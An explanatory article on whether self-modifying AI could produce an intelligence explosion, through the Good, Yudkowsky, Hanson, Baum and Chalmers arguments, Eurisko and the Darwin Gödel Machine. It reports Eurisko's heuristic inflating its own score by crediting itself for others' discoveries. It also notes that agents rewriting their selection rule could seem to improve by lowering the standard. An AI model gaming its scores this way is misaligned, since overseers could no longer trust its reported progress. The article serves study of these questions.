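# Whether self-modifying AI can produce an intelligence explosion through deliberate redesign rather than incremental additions

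## Two ways for an AI to change its own design

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises very fast because machines have taken over designing better machines. The term comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

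The version people usually cite appeared six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good started from the premise that designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, and imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass every human at all intellectual work. It could therefore design better machines than people can. Those machines could then design others, and the process could repeat.

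Even if each machine can design a slightly better one, the gains may shrink from one generation to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers later turned the argument into a proof by induction. Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that Chalmers had to assume a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. If design ability grows more slowly, machines can keep improving indefinitely while their intelligence still levels off.

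Good did not say how machines would design better machines. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and he thought people would have to understand more about the brain or about thought to build it. He declined to speculate about the later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His argument therefore covers both a machine that tests a million random variants and one that works from a theory of intelligence. It also doesn't require a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, which AI agents, people and automated tests could carry out together.

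How an AI changes its own design may still matter. In trial-and-error self-modification, it makes variants of itself and keeps those that score well on a test. In deliberate redesign, it makes a change because it understands why the change will help, or has an argument or proof that it will. Writers disagree on whether both methods could lead to an intelligence explosion, and on whether the result should be called one in both cases.

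### Levels of self-modification

Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own code, its weights (the numbers inside a neural network) or the software around it, whether or not the change helps. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, places it lowest in a three-level classification. His examples are computer viruses that rewrite their own code so that detection software will not recognise them, without changing what the code does.

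At the next level, self-improvement, changes make the system better at something, but the method of improvement stays the same. Yampolskiy's examples include genetic algorithms, which vary a program's settings and keep the variants that do best on a fixed measure. He expects returns to fall off quickly once a system has found the easy gains. Another of his examples is a program that makes other programs run faster. If someone applies it to its own code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes no gains are left. A program's ability to improve its own code is therefore not enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

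Yampolskiy's top level is recursive self-improvement, in which a system "gets better at getting better". Engineering a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory would not. The system must be able to replace its original algorithm with a completely different one, several times over, and in theory its gains grow instead of shrinking. Yampolskiy knew of no working software of this kind in 2015. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applies the same levels to current systems and places virtually all of them on the middle one.

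For sorting real systems, it is more useful to define recursive self-improvement more loosely, as improvement in which the improved system carries out, or helps carry out, the next round. This leaves open whether the gains grow or shrink, which is in dispute and should not be settled by a definition. Yampolskiy's top level also requires that the improver, the part of the process that finds and selects improvements, get better. A process is strongly self-improving if it meets this requirement and weakly self-improving if its improver stays roughly constant.

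In most cases, people still do some of the work of modifying an AI system. Yampolskiy calls the process direct when the system makes all the modifications itself, and indirect when it shares the work with human scientists or other AI systems. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree, which it calls "loop closure": how far the system itself sets the tasks, obtains the feedback, and proposes, selects and implements the changes. Loop closure doesn't determine how profound the changes are, since a system can run its whole loop unaided and make only trivial changes, while a team of people with an AI assistant can make profound ones.

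### Seed AI and Bostrom's two stages

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI theory, coined the term "seed AI" for an AI built from the start to understand and rewrite its own design. LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, describes a seed AI as a general AI that would begin with minimal intelligence and reach human level or beyond by repeatedly rewriting its source code without human intervention.

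In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts a seed AI with the "child machine" that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. As Bostrom reads Turing, a child machine has a fairly fixed architecture and develops by taking in content, whereas a seed AI can improve the architecture itself. Bostrom suggests that in the early stages these improvements might come mainly from trial and error, new information or the programmers' help. In the later stages the system should "understand its own workings sufficiently to engineer new algorithms" and new computational structures. It might get that understanding from broad general intelligence, or by crossing a threshold in one especially relevant field such as computer science.

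So trial and error is only one part of the early stage. Bostrom says that recursive self-improvement might then continue long enough to cause an intelligence explosion "under some conditions", but in that passage he does not say whether the explosion could begin while the system still relied mostly on trial and error.

Current systems do not fit the two stages well. A language model has learned a great deal of computer science before it proposes its first change to itself, so even its early attempts are informed. Yet Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no evidence that such models have complete access to their own structure, and in practice the systems have to test nearly every change they try.

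### The parts of a current system

Most self-modifying systems today are agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by repeatedly taking an action and looking at the result. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ). The θ stands for the weights of the base model, the trained neural network at the agent's centre, which is usually a large language model. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and together determine how the model responds to a given input. The network's architecture is the structure that holds these weights, made up of its layers and the connections between them.

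The Σ stands for the scaffold, the software around the base model. Ren and colleagues break it down as Σ = (p, m, T, g), where p is the prompts (standing instructions in plain language), m the memory, T the tools and g the control logic that determines what happens when. On its own, the base model answers one input and retains nothing. The scaffold lets it open files, run programs, keep notes and try again.

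An agent can therefore change either its weights or its scaffold. Changing the weights requires training, which is slow and expensive and can affect everything the agent does. The scaffold is text and ordinary code, so changes to it are quick to make and easy to undo. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe that an agent can read and edit its own scaffold, and they regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. A change must last to count, so Ren and colleagues exclude the working notes that an agent makes during a task and then throws away.

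Developers usually test whether a change helped by running a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent the code of a real software project and a description of a problem, which the agent must solve by editing the code. The score is used as a stand-in for ability, but an agent can raise it without becoming better at anything else.

### What "deliberate or trial and error" runs together

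Yampolskiy also sorts self-improving systems by how they discover improvements. Some use brute-force search, going through all possible programs up to some length and selecting one that they can prove to be better. Others have enough scientific competence to engineer their own replacement and then test it. Brute-force search proceeds without guidance about where to look but accepts a change only with proof, the strongest ground there is, while a scientific system uses its knowledge to choose what to build and relies on an experiment to judge the result. It is therefore hard to call one group deliberate and the other not, because the answer depends on whether one means how a system proposes changes or how it accepts them.

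A proposed design change may be random, as when a genetic algorithm alters settings blindly, or it may come from a theory that predicts the gain in advance. Most current systems fall in between and make informed guesses. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature that might have helped, and adds it to its own scaffold. This method is much better than chance but well short of a theory of why the agent performs as it does.

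An AI system that changes its own design can decide whether to keep a change by test, judgement or proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped the proof requirement because, in practice, nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool that helps a coding agent in one setup may confuse an agent in another. Their system instead tests each variant on a benchmark. It keeps every variant that still works and can still edit code, and the score influences how often a variant becomes the parent of new ones. Chen and colleagues rank the possible checks from formal verifiers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and they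 find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the check is stronger.

A change may add a part to an AI's design while leaving the core as it was, alter the core design, or alter the improver, meaning whatever produces the AI's improvements. The first kind is an incremental addition if the gain is small. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by the third kind, in which a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement.

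The size of a change is a further question, easily confused with the others, because a deliberate change can be tiny and blind search can find a radically different design. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes "evolutionary" from "revolutionary" styles of self-improvement and predicts that AI systems will prefer the evolutionary one. It also suggests that small optimisations on many levels could multiply together, even though the returns on each level diminish. Size can mean either how much of the design changes or how large the effect is, and changing two lines in the right place can have a larger effect than a complete rewrite elsewhere.

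A single system can use informed design at one step and trial and error at another. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) describes a method in which a language model designs a starting architecture and sets a range of alternatives, which a conventional search algorithm then explores.

### One coding agent, four changes

Suppose that a coding agent makes four changes to itself. The table gives the likeliest classification of each.

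| Change | Source of the proposal | Ground for keeping it | What it alters | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a retry step | Informed guess from failed tasks | Benchmark score | An added part | Small |
| Reorganises its memory | Informed guess from its own work | Its own judgement, or a test | An existing part of the scaffold | Small to medium |
| Rewrites its rule for choosing changes | Informed guess | Results of later rounds | The improver | Often a few lines |
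| Designs a new network architecture | Informed guess, some theory, then search | Training runs and benchmarks | The core design | Large |

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a version of its agent that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best. A short calculation could have led to the same change. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and three attempts, that is about 0.66. An agent that added the retry step because of this calculation would be redesigning itself deliberately, though the resulting code might be identical. The calculation assumes that attempts do not all fail in the same way and that the agent can recognise a good one, so a careful designer would still test the change.

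The Darwin Gödel Machine complicates the column on what the change alters, because its agent uses the same coding skill to solve tasks and to edit itself. A change that makes the agent a better coder may therefore make it better at the next self-edit, even if the change looks like only an added part.

Memory raises a similar difficulty. Reorganising the agent's notes on customers' software does not make the improver any better, but reorganising a record of which past modifications worked changes how the agent will choose the next one. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of the second kind, in an extension of the Darwin Gödel Machine where the part that proposes changes could itself be edited. The agents added a persistent memory and a way of tracking performance across generations, among other things.

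Rewriting the rule for choosing changes comes closest of the four to what Yampolskiy meant by recursion, and it is the hardest to check. A new rule may leave the current benchmark score unchanged, because its value appears only in later rounds, when other things have changed too. If an agent rewrites the rule for deciding what to try, its changes must still pass the old test, but if it rewrites the rule for deciding what to keep, it can appear to improve by lowering the standard. In their main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let the agents change the evaluation or the rule for selecting parents. In a preliminary trial, they let the agents change the selection rule but not the evaluation.

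The new architecture looks most like the redesign that Good's argument brings to mind, and AI systems have already done work of this kind. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a way for a network to relate the parts of its input to one another with less computation, and found 105 architectures that beat the previous best. The system used its analysis of earlier results to design new candidates, but it relied on experiments to find out which ones were good. The new networks did not replace the language models that designed them. For the coding agent to have redesigned itself, someone or something would have to train a new base model with the new architecture and substitute it for the old one, and the agent running on the new model would have to carry out the next round of design.

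## The argument that improving the improver matters most

The distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes comes from Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, printed in 2007). Yudkowsky argues that machine intelligence could grow faster than anything before it because its gains would improve the improver itself. He calls the stock of things the improver works on the "content base".

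### Constant improvers and changing ones

In the evolution of human ancestors, natural selection was the improver and genes were the content base. One useful adaptation opened the way to others, and language raised the value of further intelligence, so progress could speed up while natural selection worked as before. Human culture has the same structure. Brains add to a stock of knowledge, which makes more knowledge easier to acquire, but the brains themselves have hardly changed since modern humans appeared. Yudkowsky calls both processes weakly self-improving. They can still grow quickly because existing content makes it easier to add more.

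*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky's example of strong self-improvement is an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memory, it can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory.

Strong self-improvement need not be fast. If an AI has rewritten only a few small components, a gain in its general ability may let it improve them a second time but not a third. Yudkowsky calls this the "ladder question": whether each round of improvement reveals enough new improvements to make the next round possible. He expected the AI to contribute little at first compared with its programmers. He therefore refused to extrapolate from human culture in either direction. Growth might be slower than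 exponential early on and faster than exponential later.

### What a designer can change

Yudkowsky expects more from a designer than from natural selection mainly because a designer can make many interdependent changes at once. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, called codons. The 64 possible codons stand for only 20 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and a stop signal, so many codons are redundant. Reassigning one of them to a new amino acid would widen the range of proteins a cell could make, but it would also garble every existing protein whose gene used that codon, unless millions of other changes across the genome happened at the same time. Natural selection cannot plan such a set of changes, whereas a programmer can change a convention throughout a large program by making all the edits together.

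The odds of parts combining by accident fall quickly as the number of parts grows. Yudkowsky calculates that if a complete eye needed five genes, and each occurred independently in 20% of a population, one individual in 3,125 would have all five. A designer can also add a part that will only be useful later and reason about conditions that have not yet arisen, whereas natural selection acts on whole organisms according to how they did in past conditions. Yudkowsky grants that evolution has partly made up for these limits. For example, some genes control large structures, so a small mutation can produce a large, orderly change.

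These limits apply to blind variation and matter less for the kind of trial and error that AI systems now use. A language model can write all ten edits that a new feature needs and submit them for testing as one change. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps variants that score worse than their parents, so a harmful change can survive until a second change makes it useful. But something still has to come up with the right combination, because testing can only evaluate the combinations that are submitted.

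Yudkowsky also didn't expect an early AI to do much redesigning. He thought an AI of low intelligence would understand only small parts of itself and would have to work on those for which programmers could supply a clear measure of performance. He allowed that a strongly self-improving process might in theory begin without general intelligence, since evolution had managed without it. Improving the improver therefore doesn't require deliberate redesign by definition. Trial and error can also do it if the variants being tested include variants of the improver.

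### Baum's objection

In July 2006 Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, told Yudkowsky in writing that he did not understand any real distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. Yudkowsky (2006) quoted Baum at length and answered him point by point in a mailing list message, *strong and weakly self improving processes*.

Baum suggested that the top level of an intelligent system may contain very little knowledge. In a "Hayek" system, a program organised like a market, the top level is an auctioneer that picks the highest bid from other modules. Another simple top level might try out alternative modules and keep whatever works. Baum thought that such a level could stay fixed, because adding better modules underneath would presumably produce just as powerful an intelligence as improving the top. In his account, bacteria already had a simple decision-making unit, and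 evolution mostly improved the information that reached it.

He also denied that the human improver had stayed constant. Language let people pass on ways of thinking, which others then improved. His examples were the axiomatic method, recursion and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think. He believed people had developed theory of mind partly through bedtime stories and fiction. He wrote that these improvements affect thought itself. In his view, evolution had also become better at evolving, by finding meaningful chunks that it could combine in new ways.

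Yudkowsky replied that Good's idea does not depend on whether a system has a top level, or on whether that level is simple. An AI can use all of its intelligence to improve itself, and the gains may come at any level. He seems to be right. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for selecting parents is fixed, much like Baum's auctioneer, yet its agents can become better at editing themselves. A system with a fixed, simple top level can therefore be strongly self-improving.

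Yudkowsky agreed that much of the software of the human mind may be cultural. But he compared cultural instructions to sequences of lever pulls on a very complex machine, the brain, which people did not build. Advice to try to falsify one's theories may help a person but not a rock. Teaching a chimpanzee human ways of thinking can't turn it into a college student, because it lacks the "firmware" that evolution wrote into the human brain.

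Yudkowsky then made what he called a cheap shot, though a valid one. He challenged Baum to think his neurons into running at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200, or to think his mind onto a hundred times as much brain. Yudkowsky's principle was "The further down you reach, the more power," and he argued that culture cannot reach those levels, while an AI might be able to.

The neuron example shows that culture leaves part of the human improver untouched and that changes there could be enormous, but it doesn't show a difference in kind. If Baum is right about theory of mind and the axiomatic method, human culture has improved some of its improver, and Yudkowsky does not say how much of an improver must be open to change before growth becomes different in kind. Faster neurons would also be a single gain, however large, and a second round of improvement would require another. Yudkowsky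 had only an inference about the firmware, which was that it and the hardware probably both contain large flaws because evolution designed them. His codon example also suggests that, because more depends on the deeper levels of a system, a change there requires more changes elsewhere, and a designer who cannot foresee them will mostly do damage.

Baum and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how hard intelligence is to improve. Baum held that writing the software for intelligence is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that the work of finding a solution explodes as the problem grows. Yudkowsky objected that evolution would then have needed exponentially more generations for each equal step in intelligence, and the history of human ancestors looks nothing like that. He accepted that evolution may have searched only the easier designs, but argued that an AI would still make an enormous leap before it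 reached the hard ones.

### When the output does the research

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, used simple equations to show how feedback changes a growth curve. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500. The bond raises his income only once, so his total earnings after t years are 100,500t instead of 100,000t, which is still a straight line. If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holding y obeys dy/dt = 0.8 × 0.05 × y and grows exponentially, as 100,000e^(0.04t). Reinvestment creates a feedback loop, because every extra dollar raises the rate at which later dollars arrive.

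One can test for such a loop by adding to the output and seeing whether progress speeds up. Yudkowsky applied this test to Moore's law, then a doubling of computing power about every eighteen months. He guessed that the doubling would take seventeen months if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future, and nineteen if they had computers from ten years in the past. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate modern chips on such old machines. Yudkowsky had no figures from a chip maker and said he was ready to be corrected.

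He then supposed that the engineers, and the whole economy around them, were software running on the chips they made. Let s be the speed of the chips. With human engineers, speed grows exponentially with calendar time, so that s = e^t in suitable units. Now let y be the amount of research time that the engineers themselves have experienced. Speed depends on the research done, so s = e^y. But the engineers' time also passes faster on faster chips, at the rate dy/dt = s. Putting these together gives

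dy/dt = e^y

Dividing both sides by e^y and integrating gives e^(−y) = C − t, where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Hence

y = −ln(C − t)

As t approaches C, the logarithm falls without limit, so y and the speed of the chips, 1/(C − t), both go to infinity. If the chips speed up in steps, the first doubling takes eighteen months, the second takes nine because the engineers now run twice as fast, and the third takes four and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, or into about 26 if the chips speed up continuously.

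Physical limits would stop this before infinity, as Yudkowsky says, and a stall in chip technology would interrupt it. If the next advance needed ten years of research, the engineers would still need ten years of their own time, but at 64 times human speed, that would be about eight weeks on the calendar.

The blow-up also depends on his assumption that robots and sensors speed up along with the engineers. If every round included a factory step that always took a month, there could be at most one doubling a month, and growth would be no faster than exponential. The model also leaves out smarter minds, which Yudkowsky regarded as the more interesting part of the problem. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this kind of process a "speed explosion" and notes that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other.

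### Whether recursion must flatline or explode

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky generalized the example. If progress under a constant improver follows y = f(t), he modeled the recursive case as dy/dt = f(y). He expected the result either to flatline or to blow up, and thought that anything in between would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns".

His own recipe gives a counterexample. Suppose that progress under a constant improver goes as √t, so that each equal gain takes longer than the last. The recursive version is dy/dt = √y and, starting from almost nothing, its solution is y = t²/4. This curve never levels off or reaches infinity, but it grows more slowly than an exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the last. The same is true if √y is replaced by any power of y between zero and one, so a wide range of laws of diminishing returns would produce steady growth. Only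 exponential growth requires an exact law, in which dy/dt is proportional to y.

In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky also wrote that with sublinear returns the recursive version would be slower than the original. That is wrong for this example. The recursive version (t²/4) overtakes the original (√t) at about t = 2.5, although its growth is not explosive.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the matter as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment": how much further improvement a system gets by putting its gains back into improving itself. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron leads. He described three cases:

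- With k below one, the process fizzles. If returns grow only as the logarithm of the work invested, 1,000 units of work yield about 6.908 units of improvement, and reinvesting those raises the yield to only 6.915.
- With k slightly above one, progress resembles the growth of the world economy, to which any single AI contributes little. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- With k well above one, an AI that can rewrite its software or acquire more hardware improves explosively.

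A self-improvement process that dies out can still produce a large total gain. If each gain leads to further gains 0.9 times as large (k = 0.9), the total comes to ten times the first gain. A loop with k above one can also be slow. In the first nuclear reactor, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came late. Yudkowsky notes that without that delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much it returns.

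Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size. These facts count against a steep fall in returns below the human level, but they are weak evidence about returns above that level or returns to engineers working on artificial networks. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that insightful design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

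### Hanson's case for accumulated content

According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that with AI the world economy might take between a month and a year to double. But Hanson doubted that one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he rejects, in which a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds one big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its AI.

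Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help improve one another, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson observed in the debate that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. He concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

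Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because better tools added only a little engineering ability, like a bond with a low interest rate, and didn't change the engineers' brains. The case fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other, but it shows that a talented team with a long head start can build tools for improving tools and still not take off.

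Hanson also thought that the feedback in Yudkowsky's scenario was less new than it looked. Economies already use tools to make better tools, and one source of growth has opened up others before. He thought the capability of such a system depended mainly on its "knowledge", broadly understood. He argued that if changes to the improver mattered most, the largest accelerations in history should have followed them, but he found that the historical record fit this poorly. Writing arrived at about the same time as farming, but few people could write and it did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places before industry did.

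Yudkowsky answered that population and output are poor measures of how fast a process finds improvements, and that changes to the improver are too rare to explain most of the historical record. The evolution of sex, for instance, changed how natural selection worked, but its effect is hard to see in fossils. This is a fair defence against Hanson's test, but it leaves the theory with little historical support. Hanson asked what data Yudkowsky could connect his abstractions to, if not population and output.

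In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a deep theory of cities to produce a design that suddenly makes one city vastly better than all others, because cities work well by getting many details right. Hanson argued that the parts of a mind also depend on each other in intricate ways, and that no one knows enough to manage a vast redesign. Yudkowsky had argued that this interdependence means only a designer could make certain changes, but Hanson thought it would lead even a designer to get them wrong. He warned that being able to change one's own improver does not guarantee knowing how to change it usefully. Which of them is right depends largely on how well an AI could understand its own design.

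In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general. He attributes human language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear difference in architecture. If he is right, the contrast between humans and chimpanzees is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's emphasis on firmware, and an AI would advance mostly by adding tools and knowledge.

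### Methods that people or machines can extend

Chalmers puts a different condition on the step from human-level AI to something smarter. The method that produced the first human-level AI must be "extendible", meaning that it can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because having better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software is not obviously extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent.

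Chalmers thought that programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably do qualify. Developers could improve the learning algorithm and train for longer, or improve the evolutionary algorithm and run it for more generations. He doubted that direct programming would succeed, so the likelier methods on his list include forms of trial and error.

An extendible method is not enough for an explosion, because people might do all the extending, and the easy extensions might run out. Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis for the later steps, and he describes how it could fail. A 10% increase in intelligence might yield only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the total gain would approach about 21%.

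Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires only some ability, such as programming ability, that grows along with the power to create systems that have more of it. It is close to Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement, and it sets no condition on how a system finds its improvements. Chalmers says evolution might count as an indirect example of a less intelligent system creating a more intelligent one, but his argument uses "creation" to mean something more direct than variation and selection.

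## Self-modification by trial and error

Programs have tested changes to their own rules and code since at least the early 1980s, and their results are evidence of how far variation and selection can improve them. The best-known early example is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University.

### Eurisko's rules about rules

Eurisko grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program for finding new concepts in mathematics. AM stored each concept as a short piece of LISP code and made new concepts by altering the code, for example by combining two functions. It used a large set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to identify promising ideas. AM could not discover new heuristics for the fields it uncovered, and Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, considered this its ultimate limitation.

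The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too, but Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that this was much harder than he had expected. Altering the code of a useful heuristic almost always produced one that was useless or worse. The same alterations had worked on mathematical concepts because LISP is closely tied to mathematics, though not to heuristics, so a small change to the code for one concept often produced the code for another.

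Lenat therefore designed a new language for the rules. Eurisko stored every concept as a "unit" with named slots for its properties. A heuristic was also a unit, and its conditions and actions were spread over dozens of slots. Changing one slot usually gave a rule that still made sense. Because heuristics were stored in the same way as other concepts, Eurisko could apply its heuristics to themselves.

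Each unit also had a score called its Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which rose or fell with experience. Lenat's main example comes from a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 units about the game by hand. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles and adjusted the designs. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the Worth of the energy gun fell from 500 to 100 as the battles showed that ships could easily carry enough armour to stop it.

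After the energy gun failed, Eurisko derived the rule that a weapon that cannot hit anything at one range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought this was a good rule, although trial and error had produced it from a wrong diagnosis, since the gun's range had not been its main problem.

Eurisko's fleet won the game's national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played before. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet won again in 1982. It is unclear how much the program contributed to these wins. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that Lenat was the real winner and that Eurisko was a tool for simulations too tedious to do by hand. Lenat went through the results every morning, removing rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Because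 Lenat did part of the selection, the wins are weak evidence of what Eurisko could do alone.

The scoring of rules also had a loophole. One new heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible Worth, and Lenat could not at first see why. It had been adding its own name to the list of creators of other valuable discoveries. In a short history of Eurisko for the Alignment Forum, a site about AI safety, Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg compare such rules to viruses.

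Improving the rules also took a lot of effort. Lenat estimated that testing a rule took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because a rule can be judged only by the discoveries it leads to. One test might require creating and trying out a dozen concepts. Any system that improves its improver by trial and error faces a similar difficulty.

Lenat had also stored Eurisko's control loop, which chose what to work on next, as units that the program could edit. He hoped that Eurisko would improve the loop, but its edits always caused bugs, which he attributed partly to its limited knowledge of programming. Eurisko was strongly self-improving in that its rules could produce better rules, but it could not improve the control loop that directed this work. People also had to supply many new concepts and starting rules for each domain. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems*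 that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

### Hall on the "bootstrap fallacy"

Eurisko was one of many attempts that stalled. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traced them to the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which listed self-improvement among the problems AI researchers should study. In his account, some later learning programs learned from experience but only within an area their designers had defined, while the more general ones "learned" only when people programmed them. Automatic programming, in which programs write other programs, was a strong subfield until about 1980 and then largely disappeared. The main part that remained was genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, and it ran into the same limit on complexity as AM and Eurisko.

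Many researchers concluded that a machine could not improve itself without limit, and called the idea that it could the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepted the historical record but not their conclusion. The best theoretical argument for that conclusion concerns bias, a learner's built-in preference for some kinds of answer over others. A strong bias speeds up learning but narrows what the system can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck, while a weak bias leaves too much to search. Eurisko's slots can be seen as such a bias, since they made useful changes common only among rules the slots could express.

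Hall replied that the same reasoning would have predicted that evolution would stall at single-celled life. Since it did not, he inferred that some mechanism must keep the search manageable as complexity grows, although he could not say what it was. His main example was science, where individuals get stuck in their own ways of thinking, but a community can try many and keep those that fit some part of reality. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible but needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so it would start more slowly than some writers feared.

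The example of science supports less than Hall wanted, because it shows that knowledge can keep growing for centuries, which Yudkowsky classed as only weakly self-improving. Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but language models learned to program early, which removed one of the obstacles that had stopped Eurisko.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

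In the main experiment on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with one simple coding agent. It had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files, which could only replace a file as a whole. The base model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights never changed. Each of the 80 rounds produced one new agent, as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
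2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's test runs, proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a programming task.
3. The parent carries out this task on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child takes a benchmark, starting with 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Every child that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, whatever its score.

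The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the formula for a closely similar rule in their paper on Hyperagents. An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where m is the average of the three best scores so far. Suppose that m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores only 0.4 but has no children gets about 0.27, so the program is more likely to pick the weaker agent.

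After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the experiment, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. It was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but behind the best closed ones. The run took about two weeks and had what Zhang, Hu and colleagues call "significant API costs", or fees for using the model. A separate run used Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the base model during tests. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

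Each change was a modest, incremental addition to the scaffold, but together they more than doubled the score. Besides making several attempts at a task, the agent learned to view part of a file, replace a single passage and take earlier attempts into account in later ones.

Most of these gains did not depend on the model used during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the base model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9%. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

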